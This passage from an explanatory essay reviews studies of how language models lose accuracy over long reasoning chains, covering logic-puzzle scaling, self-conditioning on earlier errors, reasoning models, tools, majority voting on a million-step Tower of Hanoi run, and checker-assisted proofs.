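*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model size helps as logic puzzles grow. Each puzzle has two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Clues like "the person who likes milk is Eric" determine a single correct arrangement, and the model must fill in the whole grid correctly. N houses and M attributes allow (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements. That is 216 for three houses and three attributes, and about 10¹⁷ for six of each. The researchers sorted 1,000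 puzzles into four groups by this number.

| Model | Small (under 10³) | Medium (10³ to 10⁶) | Large (10⁶ to 10¹⁰) | Extra large (over 10¹⁰) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

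Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters doubled accuracy on small puzzles and raised it from almost nothing to 22.5% on medium ones. Every Llama model scored zero on the largest puzzles. Lin and colleagues conclude that a larger model can hardly overcome the "curse of complexity".

That conclusion is fair for the models tested, but the zero scores on extra-large puzzles are weak evidence that size has no effect. If a model's chance of solving one of these puzzles rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, it would probably still solve none of the 200. The harder puzzles also test more than chaining, because they require a solver to make a guess, follow it to a contradiction and go back. A model that writes only a few hundred tokens has little room to do this.

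### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for why accuracy per turn fell over time in the running-total task. The growing text might make each step harder, or the models might be reacting to mistakes in their own earlier answers. To separate the two, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

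Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as more wrong answers were added to the history, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length, but size did not reduce the effect of errors. Even models with over 200 billion parameters became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

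A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that restored the true total after an earlier error would therefore be marked wrong. That can't explain much of the decline, though, because restoring the total would require adding dozens of numbers at once, and none of these models could add more than a few without written reasoning.

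Self-conditioning might be expected in a system that learned to continue text in the most likely way, because after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when the page contains correct examples, which may be why larger models don't lose it.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why flawless runs are so short, because it starts only after the first error. It matters more for tasks where one mistake isn't fatal but a series of mistakes is. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in annotated records of failed AI agents, and estimate that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general research questions) resemble it. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be imitating its history or may simply have failed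 to find a better action.

The more old turns were removed from the prompt, the longer the model kept the total correct. This works because each total depends only on the previous one, and it would fail on tasks that require information from much earlier turns.

### Longer reasoning

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Gemma3 models, which aren't trained as reasoning models, still lost accuracy from planted errors when they wrote out their working.

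Writing steps down is therefore not enough by itself. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Qwen3 models did better. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right answer rather than for continuing the text plausibly, and the software deletes the model's earlier reasoning after each turn, so it reasons afresh each time. The Gemma3 models hadn't been trained as reasoning models and their earlier working stayed in the prompt, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

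Reasoning also allowed far longer chains within a single turn. When the researchers gave several words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 could add over 100. The table gives the most words each of four reasoning models could handle with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate per word that would produce 80% accuracy if errors compound, from (1 − error rate)ⁿ = 0.8, where n is the number of words.

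| Model | Words in one turn | Implied error rate per word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The numbers are rough because each model got only 20 to 50 sequences. But such a large gap between models released within months of each other fits the argument about small error rates, and all four would have looked perfect on a test of single additions.

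On the logic puzzles, reasoning made a much bigger difference than size. o1 solved 42.5% of the extra-large puzzles, while the largest Llama solved none. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and reported the best result, which slightly inflates its score. o1-preview, an earlier version, wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle on average, ten times as many as GPT-4o. The researchers measured difficulty by running Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, and counting how often it hit a contradiction and had to go back. Up to about 20 contradictions, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 tokens per contradiction. Above 30, it wrote no more as the puzzles got harder. Reasoning models in other tests also failed to increase their effort on the hardest problems.

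More reasoning doesn't always close the gap. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a variant of chess. Atomic chess uses the same board and pieces, but each capture sets off an explosion that also removes pieces on the surrounding squares. A player who knows chess has to combine this new rule with many familiar ones, and apply it again at every capture when looking several moves ahead.

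The researchers measured how much each chosen move lowered the player's chance of winning. On the same positions, the average drop was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning made the drops in atomic chess smaller, but they stayed larger than in ordinary chess. In some cases a model correctly concluded in its reasoning that a move was bad under the atomic rules but played it anyway. A model could make this mistake even if it applied the rules perfectly, because the mistake comes after the inferences.

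The ratios probably overstate the difficulty of adding a rule. Co and Konuganti chose positions in which familiar patterns are misleading. A mistake can also do more damage in atomic chess, because an explosion next to the king ends the game. The models had surely seen far more ordinary chess in training, so the ratios reflect unfamiliarity as well as the difficulty of combining rules.

### Tools

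The Z3 program that measured the difficulty of the logic puzzles also solves them, so a model that could call it would only have to translate the clues into formulas. Lin and colleagues didn't test this. On Guo and colleagues' list-sorting puzzles, access to a search program helped far more than any change to the prompt.

A tool helps by shortening the chain that the model has to carry out itself. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps, so its 50% horizon is 69 steps. If one correct call to a program replaces 100 steps and the model gets 99% of its calls right, errors still compound, but over calls instead of steps. The horizon becomes 69 calls, which cover 6,900 of the original steps.

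Sinha and colleagues note two limits to this approach. Many kinds of reasoning are too loosely defined to turn into a program, so the model has to do some steps itself. It also has to call the right tools in the right order, which is itself a plan it must carry out.

### Repeated attempts and self-checks

If a model sometimes gets a problem right, one might ask it many times and keep the best answer. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with GPT-4o.

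| Method | All puzzles | Large puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 31.7% | 2.5% |
| One answer, then a request to find and fix any mistakes | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 32 answers, chosen by a separate scoring model | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| 32 answers, chosen by majority vote | 38.0% | 7.0% |
| 128 answers, counted as a success if any is right | 69.1% | 49.0% |

The last row shows that GPT-4o could produce a correct solution to about half of the large puzzles given enough attempts, but the correct solution was hard to identify. Voting selects the model's most frequent answer, which is usually wrong on hard puzzles. Raising the number of votes from 32 to 128 didn't help.

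The last row also shows that repeated attempts at one puzzle are not independent. If every attempt at every large puzzle had a 2.5% chance of success, the model would solve about 96% of the puzzles within 128 attempts. It solved 49%, so it must have had a higher chance on some puzzles and failed nearly every time on the rest.

Sinha and colleagues also found that voting improved Gemma3 12B's accuracy only slightly, even with enough votes per turn to match the number of tokens it would have used to reason in writing. Written reasoning improved accuracy a lot. In that test, the model received two words per turn and mostly couldn't add them without reasoning, so most of the votes were wrong.

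Asking models to check their own totals had mixed results. In every turn, the researchers told the model to verify its last total and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up their context windows, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking, which takes many steps itself when the sum is long.

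### A million moves without an error

Voting can work extremely well when each vote covers one easy step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training.

Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to reply with a single move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so the model couldn't imitate earlier errors. The model could also use the previous move to work out where it was in the strategy. The prompts lacked this information when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into short prompts.

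For every move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the vote, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, about what Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length, the chances are as follows.

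| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about a thousand times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The researchers required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly, using over three million answers.

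The vote has to come after every move. If the model listed all the moves before the vote, hardly any two lists would match, and a correct one would almost never appear. In the researchers' formula, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

As the number of disks increased, the error rate per move stayed about the same, which suggests that the number of disks matters little when the model sees only one position at a time.

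The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the model only had to carry them out, and in this puzzle the correct move is never in doubt. They report promising early results from a version that divides up long multiplications by itself. It is still unclear whether someone can split a less orderly problem into steps that a model usually gets right.

### When errors are shared

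The formula assumes that the error rate is the same for every move. Suppose instead that the model always gives the same wrong answer on one move in a thousand and gets all the others right. Its average accuracy would still be 99.9%, but it would fail on about a thousand of the million moves, however many votes were taken.

More votes reduce accuracy if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one, because voting makes the more common answer more likely to win. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by one vote gives the correct result 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers this to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%.

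Meyerson and colleagues found some shared errors in their own run. If errors were independent, the first two answers should both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. The system therefore discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or badly formatted and requested new ones. This reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

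An earlier trial on 10,000 moves hadn't revealed the problem, because no move was wrong in both of two runs. A problem that affects only a few moves in a million probably won't appear in a sample of 10,000, but a single such move can ruin the whole run. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the answers have less in common.

The same issue arises when one model checks another's work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends measuring how often a checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and the checker accepts 20% of the wrong steps and rejects 5% of the right ones. If the model redoes every rejected step, the share of wrong steps falls to about 0.2%, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to about 330. The gain is much smaller if the checker tends to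 miss the mistakes the model tends to make.

### Computer-checked proofs and easy questions

A formal proof is a long chain of steps in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can check every step. By late 2026, AI had helped produce such proofs for some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention OpenAI's AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also mention a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

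These proofs are strong evidence against any fixed limit on how long a chain of reasoning AI systems can complete. They don't show that a model can write thousands of steps without a mistake, because the proof checker rejects mistakes and the model can try again. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and a perfect checker tests every step, a proof of 1,000 steps takes about 1,100 step attempts. Without a checker, the model would need around 10⁴⁶ attempts at the whole proof to get one right. But a checker can confirm only that a step is valid. The system still has to find steps that lead to the result, which is the hard part of most mathematics.

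Few everyday tasks have a perfect checker, so most depend more on the model's own reliability. Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a test of this reliability in November 2026. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers consistently across versions and repeated runs.

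*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of the question families. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. With several tries, all five could solve every family, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't always use them successfully.

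The exam gives a rough idea of the error rate on simple steps, but it doesn't test chaining because its questions don't depend on one another. Repeated chances to make an error account for a drop of roughly this size. If each answer has a 97% chance of being correct, four independent answers are all correct only 89% of the time. An agent that made errors at the same rate in a chain of simple steps, with nothing to catch them, would have a 50% horizon of about 23 steps.

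That figure would be too pessimistic for most work, because the researchers kept a question in the exam only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had failed it at least once in four attempts. Visual tasks also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong facts.
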